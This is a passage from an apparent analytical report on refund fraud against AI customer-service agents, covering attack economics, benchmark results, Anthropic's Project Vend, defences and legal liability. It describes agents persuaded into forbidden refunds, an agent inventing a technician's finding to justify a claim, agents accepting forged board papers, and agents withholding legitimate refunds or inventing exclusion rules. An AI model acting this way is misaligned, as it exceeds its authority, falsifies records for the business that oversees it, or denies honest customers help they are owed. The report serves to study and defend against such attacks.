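Attackers can test an AI agent far more often than they could test a human service desk, and a method that works once is more likely to work again. However, the agent takes no bribes, and the business can give it new instructions within minutes. The comparison below rests mainly on reasoning, because the experiments in this section did not test human staff in the same conversations.

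| Feature | Human representative | AI agent | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | The attacker queues and talks to one person at a time | Answers at once and can hold many conversations together | Attacker |
| Patience | May give in, or hang up, to end a tiring call | Doesn't tire, but may lose track of its instructions in a very long exchange | Unclear |
| Consistency | Depends on who answers | Similar in every conversation | Attacker before a patch, business after it |
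| Memory of earlier attempts | Remembers some of their own calls, but not a colleague's | Has whatever records the business supplies | Depends on the records |
| Suspicion | May notice a hesitation or a rehearsed story | Usually has only the text and the account record | Probably the attacker |
| Retraining | The business has to brief every employee | One change reaches every conversation | Business |
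| Bribery | Can take money to approve a claim | Cannot, though the people who control it can | Business |

Whether an agent remembers a customer's earlier attempts depends on how the business sets it up. Refund fraudsters who were refused by one employee used to try another who had not heard the earlier call, and an agent that starts every conversation with no history has the same weakness. The business could instead save each refusal to the customer's record, where the agent would find it next time. That would hinder someone who retries with the same account, but not someone who opens a new account for each attempt.

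Bribery remains possible when software replaces the representative. Refund vendors advertise insiders who approve claims. They can't bribe a model, but they could bribe an engineer who sets its refund limits, and one corrupt engineer could do more damage than one corrupt call handler. However, there are fewer such people to bribe, and a change to software is easier to trace than a lie on the telephone.

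Quick retraining helps only if the agent follows its new instructions. In the main experiment below, the written policy already prohibited everything the attackers wanted.

### Why consistency matters

Suppose a hundred stories might persuade a shop to grant a $40 credit. Each story works on human staff one time in ten, depending on who answers, whereas ten of them always work on an AI agent and the rest never do. A fraudster who picks a story at random has a one-in-ten chance in either case.

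The difference appears once somebody publishes the ten stories that work on the agent. People who copy them succeed every time, while people who copy a story to use on human staff still succeed only one time in ten. If the credit sells for $28 and each attempt costs $2, as in an earlier example, the average profit per attempt is

human staff: 0.1 × $28 − $2 = $0.80

AI agent: 1 × $28 − $2 = $26.

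Knowing what works is therefore worth more than 30 times as much against the agent. But the agent's consistency also helps the business once it notices the problem. Extra training might cut the success rate against human staff from 10 per cent to 5, whereas repairing the agent's credit tool can block the exploit in every conversation.

Real agents are less consistent than this. In the competitions described in the previous section, repeated attacks on the strongest models worked at least half the time, but not always.

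If an exploit relies on a weakness in the model, it may work at every shop that uses the same model with similar instructions and tools, and an update from the model's developer may fix the weakness at all of them. A missing check in one shop's refund tool affects only that shop, unless others bought the same software.

### How often current models give way

The most detailed results for 2026 models come from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, who wrote 17 attacks on their simulated retailer and made nine versions of each by changing the names and orders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer. After trying every tactic, it asked for something the policy did allow, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account.

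The headline failure rate includes both refusals of that legitimate request and forbidden actions, but only the forbidden actions benefit an attacker. The researchers replayed every conversation to separate the two.

| Model | Unauthorised action | Only withheld legitimate help | All failures | All failures when an honest request came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.2% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
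| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

The three models at the bottom, all from 2025, took unauthorised actions about four times as often as Opus 4.8. Small gaps between models mean little because the test has only 17 basic stories. The researchers estimate that a single model's overall failure rate is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

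The choice of story mattered more than the choice of model. Attacks on the rules about final-sale goods and who may collect an order never caused a failure in any of the six models, while attacks on the refund destination and the contact details for account recovery succeeded in causing failures more than 90 per cent of the time on average. These rates count withheld help as a failure, but they suggest that failures cluster around particular rules, which makes a copied method valuable.

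Failures rose by an average of 17 percentage points when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest request. Equally long conversations without that request caused no extra failures, and sending two of the models the full policy again just before the attack made no difference overall. This suggests that the agents were not simply losing track of their policy as the conversation grew. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the earlier success builds trust. But the effect is far from general, since three of the 17 stories account for about two-thirds of the increase. Failures in the story about a credit for a missed promotion rose from 7 per cent to 91 per cent, while in four stories they stayed level or fell.

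Models handled pressure very differently in individual conversations. In one, Mistral Large 3 twice refused to send a $129.99 store credit to an outside email address. The customer then questioned whether its records were up to date. The agent issued the credit to see whether the system would allow it, and took the success as proof that a supervisor had approved it. Given the same story, Opus 4.8 refused eight different approaches over fifteen messages, then completed the refund that the policy allowed.

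In another, Mistral Large 3 shipped a free replacement for a $1,899 sofa, although the policy requires a technician to inspect the damage first. No technician had visited, but the agent entered a technician's finding as the reason. Anyone who checked the order later would see a properly documented claim. A business that relies on such records could take much longer to notice an exploit.

### What the benchmarks leave out

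Many of these tests build on τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which one language model plays a customer with ordinary requests and another plays an agent with tools and a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the next version, τ²-bench, which covers airlines, shops and telecoms and includes requests that the agent must refuse. An agent passes only if both the final database and what it told the customer are correct.

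Nakash and colleagues turned τ-bench into a security test. They ran an airline agent without its policy to find cases where it would do something forbidden, then used an adversarial customer to test those cases.

Checking the database matters because a conversation can look harmless. Hashemi Rad and colleagues note that a judge who read only the dialogue in the store-credit case would have found nothing wrong. Zhang's 100 scripts also targeted customer service, but the five models had no tools, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only the first replies. That method can miss an agent that gives a correct reply but still pays, and it can count a promise as a successful attack even if no tool would have carried it out.

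Scores also depend on how carefully the researchers wrote the rules. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) warns that small ambiguities in a policy can change whether a conversation counts as a success. A real shop's policy probably has more ambiguities, and its customers have a reason to look for them.

Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared the two in sales conversations. After the seller pushed to close the deal, real customers resisted 18.9 per cent of the time and simulated ones 10.7 per cent. The study covered shoppers rather than fraudsters, so it doesn't show whether simulated attacks are too strong or too weak.

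Some pushy customers are honest. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a rushed customer whose order went to the wrong place. The customer asks for a preferred refund method, asks once for a human, and then accepts whatever the policy allows. An agent that treats every such customer as a fraudster will lose sales. Withheld help already accounted for more than half of all failures in tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues.

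### The shop that gave away its stock

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend tested a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, by having it run a small shop with real goods in the company's San Francisco office. Staff messaged it on Slack.

In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to lower their own prices. Claudius also gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point. Anthropic found that Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes.

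Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The company added better tools for tracking customers and costs, and made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The better model and tools explain only part of this improvement, because Anthropic added no new defences against jailbreaks and acknowledges that staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

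The company also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those cost the shop the whole sale. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing the same underlying model and therefore many of the same weaknesses. A business that uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem, whereas two human colleagues are at least fooled by different things.

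Anthropic then invited outsiders to try, installing a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks in November 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to make everything free for a day. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

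The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, held out for a while. The journalist who had sent the 140 messages then produced forged board papers purporting to suspend the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

A human shopkeeper who falls for a sad story usually loses money on only one sale. In the newsroom, when one person persuaded the software, the price changed for everybody, and the others could see in the shared chat which approaches worked. Attempts also took only time, and the journalists enjoyed making them.

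Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its rules as the record of past conversations grew. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found no such effect in their tests, but their longer conversations averaged about 12 customer messages, a small fraction of what Claudius processed. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use. Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. A shop with fixed prices in its checkout software would not have let a chat message change them.

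### When the customer is software too

Attackers can also use an AI model to conduct the conversation. In the polite version of the test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, conversations with two of the agents averaged about eight customer messages. Suppose such a conversation takes a person ten minutes, or $2.50 of labour at $15 an hour, and a model does it for 10 cents. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average cost of finding a working method also depends on what else each attempt requires.

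| What each attempt requires | Search by a person | Search by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the conversation | $2,500 | $100 |
| A new account costing $2 | $4,500 | $2,100 |
| An established account costing $150 | $152,500 | $150,100 |

Automation helps an attacker most where anyone can start a conversation without an account, but it saves almost nothing where each attempt uses up an established account.

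A commercial model might refuse to take part. GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally declined to play the dishonest customer, but the researchers excluded only eight of 918 conversations from the main comparison because of refusals or technical faults. The shop was simulated, and the model might refuse more often if asked to deceive a real one.

The six agents failed an average of 20 per cent of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol had only a goal and the facts of the order, and 39 per cent of the time when it also had a story and tactics that people had written for that situation. A criminal who gives a model a tested method may therefore do much better than one who simply tells it to get a refund.

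There is little public evidence of criminals automating attacks on shops' agents. The clearest example in Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) targeted people instead. Visa found a network of fraudulent websites, each with an AI agent that offered victims fake customer support for days or weeks to keep them from contacting their banks. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) adds that criminals are experimenting with systems that find targets, hold conversations and carry out transactions without human help, but it gives no case in which such a system obtained a refund.

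### Photographs of damage that never happened

Fraudsters already use AI to make evidence for refund claims. *AI Food Fraud* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that British hospitality businesses were facing a rise in fake complaints from people using AI-generated images to get refunds and free meals.

Meal refunds are usually too small to justify a refund vendor's minimum fee or a forger's charge for a photograph, but a customer who can make a convincing picture at home for almost nothing keeps the whole refund. Faking a photograph used to take more effort than taking a real one. That difference has largely disappeared, whether a person or an AI agent reviews the picture.

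Honest customers can also suffer if their genuine evidence is mistaken for a fake. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a firm that handles insurance claims, raises this concern in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026). Suppose 5 of every 100 complaints include a fake photograph, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the genuine photographs. It will flag 4.5 fakes and 4.75 genuine photographs on average, so slightly more than half of the flagged customers will be honest.

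### Counting posts about "AI Agent"

The most quoted sign of criminal interest in agents comes from Visa, which announced in November 2025 that posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground communities had risen by more than 450 per cent over six months, compared with the previous six. Visa's longer report gives the increase as 477 per cent.

Visa did not publish the number of posts, so the 477 per cent rise could be from 20 posts using the phrase to about 115, or from 20,000 to about 115,000. Visa also did not say how much the communities had grown. The phrase was becoming common everywhere in 2025, which Stern describes as the year AI agents were supposed to arrive. A post sharing a news story or advertising a coding tool could have counted as much as one planning a crime.

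The count also doesn't show how many posts were about attacks on agents. Visa says criminals were discussing how to automate social engineering, data extraction and transactions, which suggests the posts were about using agents against people and payment systems. A post about tricking a shop's support agent would be counted only if it included the phrase, so one that called the target a "chatbot" instead would be missed.

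Visa reported in the same announcement that malicious transactions started by bots had risen by 25 per cent in six months, and by 40 per cent in the United States. These figures come closer to measuring actual crime, but a "bot" can be a simple script that tests stolen card numbers, and Visa was also promoting its own system for verifying shopping agents. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that criminals use AI to automate their work and change tactics faster, but does not update the count. When that report came out, a Visa executive said in American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) that AI had greatly reduced the skill needed to commit fraud.

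Independent researchers have found more uneven adoption of generative AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated up to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Generative AI had spread through the communities where people exchange knowledge, but those focused on document forgery, bank fraud and money laundering had hardly adopted it. The study provides little evidence about refund vendors in particular, because only 617 of the posts came from the refund community and much of the refund trade takes place on Telegram.

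Few other studies could show how much of the forum discussion concerns attacks on deployed agents. In March 2026 Hughes and colleagues called most research on criminal use of generative AI speculative, and found only three studies that used data from forums, one of which covered 160 threads. To measure that share, researchers would have to read a random sample of posts and label each one by hand, as Sun and colleagues did with 4,000 threads when they measured the refund trade.

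## Which defences make exploitation unprofitable?

The most useful defence is ordinary software, outside the model, that checks every payment an agent proposes. If an exploit gets past that check, a fast shutdown limits how much a crowd can take, while early detection does the same for a small group. Most other defences reduce the profit from each attempt, and many also inconvenience honest customers.

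### Putting numbers on each defence

In the earlier example, each person made two attempts a day, half the attempts succeeded, and each success was worth $100. The business noticed after losing $5,000 and took two days to respond. The loss formula is D + m × a × p × v × R, and the table changes one part of it at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Total loss, 5,000 users | Average take per user | Total loss, ten users | Average take per user |
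|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,005,000 | $201 | $7,000 | $700 |
| Success rate halved | $505,000 | $101 | $6,000 | $600 |
| $20 cap per success | $205,000 | $41 | $5,400 | $540 |
| Business notices after losing $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $200 | $3,000 | $300 |
| One-hour response | $25,800 | $5 | $5,040 | $504 |
| $20 cap and one-hour response | $9,200 | $2 | $5,010 | $501 |

With a crowd of 5,000, the $20 cap saves $800,000 and the one-hour response saves about $979,000. A business that still took two days to respond would need a cap of about $2 to save as much as the one-hour response does.

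Neither change does much against ten users, who make most of their money before the business notices. Noticing sooner helps far more against them, but makes almost no difference against a crowd that can take $5,000 in 14 minutes.

Someone working alone can still take about $5,000 under the cap, but needs 252 days instead of 52. If the exploit also has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing each day, the cap cuts that person's expected take from about $1,000 to $200.

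### Why ordinary code should approve payments

If an agent can send any amount to any destination, the business's only protection is the model's resistance to persuasion. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

An agent is safer if it can only propose refunds and a separate service approves each proposal, refuses it or passes it to a person. If that service is a program that compares the requested amount with the amount paid, the customer's story doesn't affect the result, and repeating the request 5,000 times doesn't make approval more likely.

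Suppose a customer of the kitchen-appliance shop says that a $450 coffee machine never arrived. The customer wants the refund on a new gift card, sent to an email address that isn't on the account, and persuades the agent to agree. The agent submits the order number, amount, reason and destination to the refund service, which makes these checks:

| Check | Where the facts come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
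| Does the order belong to this customer? | Login record | Yes |
| Has anyone recently changed the account's email address or password? | Account log | No |
| Did the customer pay $450, and has the shop already refunded any of it? | Payment records | Paid in full, no earlier refund |
| Is the destination the original card or a gift card already on the account? | Payment records | No |
| Did the parcel arrive? | Courier's record | Yes, but there is no photograph |
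| Is the amount within the $300 limit for automatic refunds? | Shop's policy | No |

The service rejects the proposal because of the destination and returns the reason to the agent. The agent explains this to the customer, who accepts a refund to the original card, and the agent submits a new proposal. The destination is now acceptable, but a person must still judge the amount and the delivery record.

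The reviewer should see the original records as well as the agent's summary, since the agent may have made up a detail, as one did in the sofa test described earlier. The reviewer asks the courier where the driver scanned the parcel, learns that it was two streets away, and approves the refund. The service pays the refund and stores a unique reference for it, so a repeated request can't trigger a second payment.

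*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a similar series of checks on the tool, the destination, the amount and repeated requests. If any check fails or produces an error, the system refuses the action. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also treats the model's stated reason for an action as untrusted and checks where important values came from. For example, a shop could accept a refund destination from its payment records, but not one that appears only in an email.

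Explaining a refusal helps honest customers. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asks for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard after paying with a gift card. The check blocks the refund and returns the reason, the customer agrees to have the money returned to the gift card, and the second proposal goes through.

Human review costs money, so the shop should set its limit where a review saves more than it costs. If a review costs $7.50, 5 per cent of claims are false and the reviewer catches half of those, each review saves an average of 2.5 cents per dollar claimed, so it pays for itself only on claims above $300. Fraudsters who discover the limit will claim slightly less, so the shop should also review a random sample of smaller claims.

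### How well outside checks work

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a $1,200 refund request that they should have passed to a person. Without an outside check, the agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 limit in code, no refund exceeded $500, but the agents still issued nine $500 refunds that nobody had asked for.

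In another test, company policy required the agent to offer a free extension and then a credit before giving a refund. Agents paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. When code enforced the order of the steps, none did, and the number of fully correct conversations rose from 20 to 27. The researchers work for a company that sells such controls, and both tests used a simulated business.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into sending money. Under permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, all 879 attempts failed. But that level had a transfer limit of $0, so an honest customer couldn't have sent money either. The contest is therefore better evidence of how easily people can persuade a model than of how well a realistic check works. Uchibeke founded the company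 whose software the contest tested.

More realistic checks prevent only some failures. Hashemi Rad and colleagues added coded checks to their simulated retailer, which cut the average failure rate across six models from 39 to 31 per cent. In about 22 per cent of conversations, the agents' only failure was withholding legitimate help, so even a perfect block on forbidden actions might have left the failure rate near that level.

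The researchers also tried a second language model that read the whole conversation and reviewed each proposed action. It reduced failures slightly more, to 30 per cent, but it was worse for honest customers. The coded checks raised a combined score for refusing attacks and completing similar honest requests by 8.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for the reviewing model. The reviewing model lowered the score for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which already resisted attacks relatively well.

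Good checks can also help agents serve ordinary customers. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) added coded rules to agents handling simulated airline and retail requests. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for airlines and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for retail, while average running time changed by less than 7 per cent. The rules caught the agents' mistakes and let them try again.

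Stricter rules can make an agent much less useful. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-4o, on tasks where the material it read might contain hidden instructions.

| Rule | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's request to the model, with no outside check | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Also block important actions after the agent reads untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |
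| Also check whether the user requested the action and where its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Code also can't check everything. *Sapien* (2026) points out that a rule may need to depend on the agent's earlier actions, and that some judgements, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, are hard to specify exactly. A refund service can confirm that an order exists, but not that a blender arrived broken. Any attacker can also exploit a mistake in the code, as apparently happened with Meta's faulty email check, so the business has to test the checks too.

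### What training and filters add

Developers can train a model to resist manipulation, and businesses can add filters that look for attacks in the text it receives. Both lower the success rate of attacks, but attackers can partly make up for this with more attempts.

Safeguards helped in two tests, neither of which involved refunds. In one, attackers made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current, as it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that the safeguards cut the chance of at least one success from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. In the other, the programming test described earlier, detectors helped the newer Claude Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded in nearly half the scenarios.

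Filters that block particular phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword a request in countless ways. David C advises businesses to be wary of any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity-related programming tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A shop's agent could have a similar problem, so the shop should test a new model on honest complaints as well as attacks.

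### Smaller and slower payouts

A cap on how much an agent can give out reduces the value of each successful exploit. If a $100 gift card sells for $70 and half the attempts work, an average attempt brings in $35 before costs. With a $20 cap and the same resale rate, it brings in $7. If each attempt costs $10, the cap turns an average profit of $25 into a loss of $3.

A $20 limit suits goodwill credits for late parcels, but most refunds for goods would exceed it and need human review. Attackers can respond by making many small claims. Uchibeke acknowledges that checking payments one at a time misses this, so the service also needs limits on each customer's total and on the shop's total for the day.

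Delaying payouts gives the business time to cancel them before anyone can spend the money. Sun and colleagues found that fraudsters who received gift cards bought goods with fast shipping to use up the balance before the merchant noticed.

Suppose the shop holds each refund for three days. In the example with no other defence, the crowd of 5,000 gets nothing, because the shop stops the exploit after about two days and can cancel every false claim. If only ten people use the exploit, it lasts seven days, and they still receive the refunds from the first four, or $4,000 instead of $7,000. These figures assume that the shop counts refunds when it approves them and can separate false claims from honest ones.

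Honest customers also wait three days, which may be hard for someone who needs the money to buy a replacement. The shop could pay long-standing customers immediately, but this would make their accounts more valuable to thieves.

### Making accounts harder to use up

Limits on each account reduce the number of attempts per person. They also reduce the number of people who can take part, if new accounts are expensive enough. A phone check that costs an attacker 26 cents does little to protect a $100 credit.

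An established account costs more. If one costs $150 and an average attempt brings in $35, the buyer needs at least five attempts to make a profit. A shop that blocks the account after four attempts makes the purchase unprofitable, unless the buyer can use the account for something else. With the $20 cap, the buyer would need 22 attempts.

Sun and colleagues recommend closer checks on claims from new accounts, accounts with many earlier claims and accounts linked to one the merchant closed for fraud. The date of the order can also help reveal a stolen account. Stolen passwords took an average of seven days to appear in criminal collections, so someone who buys a stolen account may struggle to find one with a very recent order.

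These signs are much weaker when the account is genuine. Clients of refund vendors hand over their own shop accounts, and organisers of promotion abuse recruit ordinary customers. A limit on claims still works in those cases, because the organiser needs another willing customer once the shop stops accepting claims from the previous one.

Stronger identity checks work best when someone tries to change where money or goods will go. Sun and colleagues suggest that a merchant should send a replacement to a new address only after the account holder confirms it through two-factor authentication. This stops many thieves, but not an account holder who is lying. It can also lock out honest customers who have lost their phones, so they need another way to prove who they are.

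### Noticing an exploit sooner

A daily alarm can miss a group that limits how much it takes each day. In the earlier example, 19 people together took $1,900 a day to stay below a $2,000 alarm. Over 30 days they would take $57,000, and a monthly total for each type of refund would make that much easier to see. The group could respond by spreading its claims across several tools or shops.

The shop can also watch for failed attacks that come before a successful one. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. If one attempt in a thousand works, an attacker will fail 999 times on average before succeeding. A sudden rise in refused refunds may therefore reveal an attack before the shop loses anything. Somebody has to investigate, because the rise may also have an innocent cause, such as a courier losing a large number of parcels.

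Fraud teams can search public forums and Telegram channels for their shop's name, try any method they find on a test copy of the agent, and fix the weakness if the method works. A bug bounty gives people who find weaknesses a reason to report them to the shop.

Monitoring public channels will miss methods that people keep private. In the Instagram case, it might have shortened the final rush but would probably have done little for the earliest victims.

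Button and colleagues suggest that investigators could go further by joining fraud groups, posing as vendors, leaving fake bad reviews, or hiring a vendor through a specially created customer account and then refusing to pay. These tactics would undermine the trust that vendors and clients depend on, but they could also lead groups to admit fewer strangers, which would make later monitoring harder. The researchers say any such operation needs a clear legal and ethical framework, and they have no results showing how well it would work.

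### Switching off one power

A business will hesitate to stop a bad refund if doing so means shutting down its whole agent. It can act faster if staff can turn off each of the agent's powers separately. For example, they could turn off store credits while the agent continues to track parcels and answer questions, and honest customers who need a credit could go to a human queue.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 honest credit requests a day, and each one costs an extra $5 if staff handle it. Turning the tool off for an hour then costs about $208. A crowd of 5,000 using the exploit costs the shop about $20,800 an hour, so a one-hour shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the exploit is real is above about 1 per cent. Staff should therefore be able to turn the tool off before they understand the fault.

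After a shutdown, an attacker may try the same method on another tool. Attackers may also send suspicious requests just to trigger a shutdown. When Meta paused one route to its support products, it left others open, so staff also need to check every route to the same capability.

### Which measures customers accept

Sun and colleagues discussed their proposed countermeasures with two large American merchants. Both confirmed that they suffered from refund fraud, and one worried about making things harder for legitimate customers. The merchants were reluctant to share data about attacks or help test the countermeasures, so the study doesn't show how much fraud any countermeasure would prevent.

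The researchers then surveyed shoppers in North America through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In a pilot survey, 60 per cent of the answers looked rushed or illogical, so they limited the main survey to workers whom Amazon had recognised as reliable and received 236 usable responses.

| Measure | Did not mind | Would continue shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before a change of delivery address | 94.9% | 93.6% |
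| Separate parcels for expensive goods | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Investigation after a claim | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| PIN for spending a gift card | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Second contact address for security alerts | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| Returning expensive goods at a local store | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Providing extra proof for a refund without a return | 75.4% | 68.6% |

Shoppers were most willing to accept measures that protected their accounts or required little work. The least popular measure was asking for extra proof, which makes more work for someone who may already have lost a parcel. One participant objected to the inconvenience of proving they had been inconvenienced, and others asked how anyone could prove that a delivery had not come. About a quarter of those who objected to giving extra proof would still do so for valuable goods if it didn't take too much effort.

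These answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, because nobody in the survey was waiting for a refund. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the question about local returns, thinking they would have to travel to the merchant's own store when a nearby parcel shop might have been enough.

Asking customers for extra proof is also less useful than it was in 2021. Sun and colleagues recommended requesting a video of the product with a handwritten reference number, which was hard to forge at the time. AI has since made fake evidence much easier to produce. Merchants can collect some evidence without asking the customer. The researchers suggest photographing goods during packing, which would help settle claims about empty boxes and missing items. A merchant can also check the parcel's recorded weight and where the courier delivered it.

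### The cost of refusing an honest claim

A shop that demands too much proof can lose more than it saves. Suppose 1,000 customers report a missing $100 parcel and 50 of them are lying. Stopping every false claim would save at most $5,000. If the demand for proof drives away 10 per cent of the 950 honest customers, the shop loses 95 customers. It loses money overall if they would have brought in more than about $53 each in future profit.

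A wrongful refusal can also seriously harm the customer, who may have lost a week's wages and have no practical way to appeal. An agent could repeat that mistake thousands of times. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that remember earlier conversations, includes a scenario about customers who return more than 15 per cent of their purchases. An agent reads a claim on a forum that these customers are always trying to get free items when they ask for a refund without a return. It turns the claim into a rule and automatically declines their requests. Someone who buys three sizes of shoe to find one that fits could easily exceed the limit.

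Button and colleagues recommend an industry database of refund fraudsters, which would list people only when there is enough evidence for a possible prosecution, and only for a limited time. Cifas, which funded their study, already runs fraud databases and could benefit from the idea. A shared database would stop a known offender from starting again at the next shop, but it could also spread one shop's mistake to many others. If a thief uses a stolen account, the database may name the victim, so people need to be able to see and correct their entries.

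### Moving to a weaker target

When one shop becomes harder to exploit, some attackers will try another. Users in the channels that Button and colleagues studied warned one another about retailers where refunding was "dead" or a method no longer worked. Organisers move too. Police took the forums Nulled and Cracked offline in early 2025, but Cracked was back by April, and the researchers expected vendors to wait or go elsewhere.

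A shop can save money without reducing fraud as a whole. Suppose an attacker makes $33 per attempt at either of two shops, and one introduces a cap that cuts the profit to $5. The attacker can switch to the other shop and earn as much as before. If the second shop uses a different agent and the attacker has to spend $2,000 finding a new method, switching earns $28 more per attempt than staying, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to make at least 72 attempts before a patch.

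If the agent becomes hard to persuade, attackers may instead target staff at the same business, by going to the person who reviews exceptions or phoning the ordinary service desk. The reviewer therefore needs firm limits too, and a record of what the agent has already refused.

A supplier that provides refund software to many shops can update all of them at once to check where refunds are being sent. This makes it harder for an attacker to use the same method at another shop.

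## Who bears the loss, and who is punished?

When an AI agent misleads an honest customer, the business will probably have to pay. The business has much better grounds for refusing to pay someone who knew that the agent had made a mistake. Lying to get a refund is a crime, and American courts have jailed members of several refund groups, but most of those groups' clients have escaped prosecution.

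### The airline chatbot that got the policy wrong

The best-known ruling comes from a small claim in Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

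The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the business owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement. They must also show that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, answered that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that customers have no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. C$650.88 of this was the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, and the rest was interest and fees.

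The decision carries little legal weight. It did not come from a court, as the American Bar Association's Business Law Today acknowledges. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada failed to supply the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never decided whether a suitable disclaimer would have protected the airline. Still, more than two years later, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) traced companies' legal exposure for chatbot errors to this case.

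Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's answer. A customer who has only been promised a bargain has usually lost nothing yet, and would have to show that the agent's promise created a binding contract.

### Authority, mistake and bad faith

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the law on human representatives to chatbots. Under that law, a business can be bound by what it allows its representative to do (actual authority) and by what its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the representative can do (apparent authority). A shop that puts its name on an agent and calls it customer service may therefore have to honour an ordinary discount the agent grants, even if the shop's private instructions forbid it.

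Hinojosa argues that businesses should bear this risk because they choose and control the system, while customers cannot see its limits. On this view, a standard disclaimer should not protect the business, since customers would still rely on an official support channel. These are arguments about how courts should rule. They apply most easily to honest customers, because someone who knows that an agent has no power to grant a discount cannot reasonably rely on its appearance of authority.

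The business may also be able to argue unilateral mistake. A court can refuse to enforce a contract if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. If a shop's agent offers a $450 coffee machine for $405, a customer would have no reason to suspect an error, but almost anyone would suspect one at $4.50. At $200 the answer is less clear, and the record of the conversation could show what the customer was thinking.

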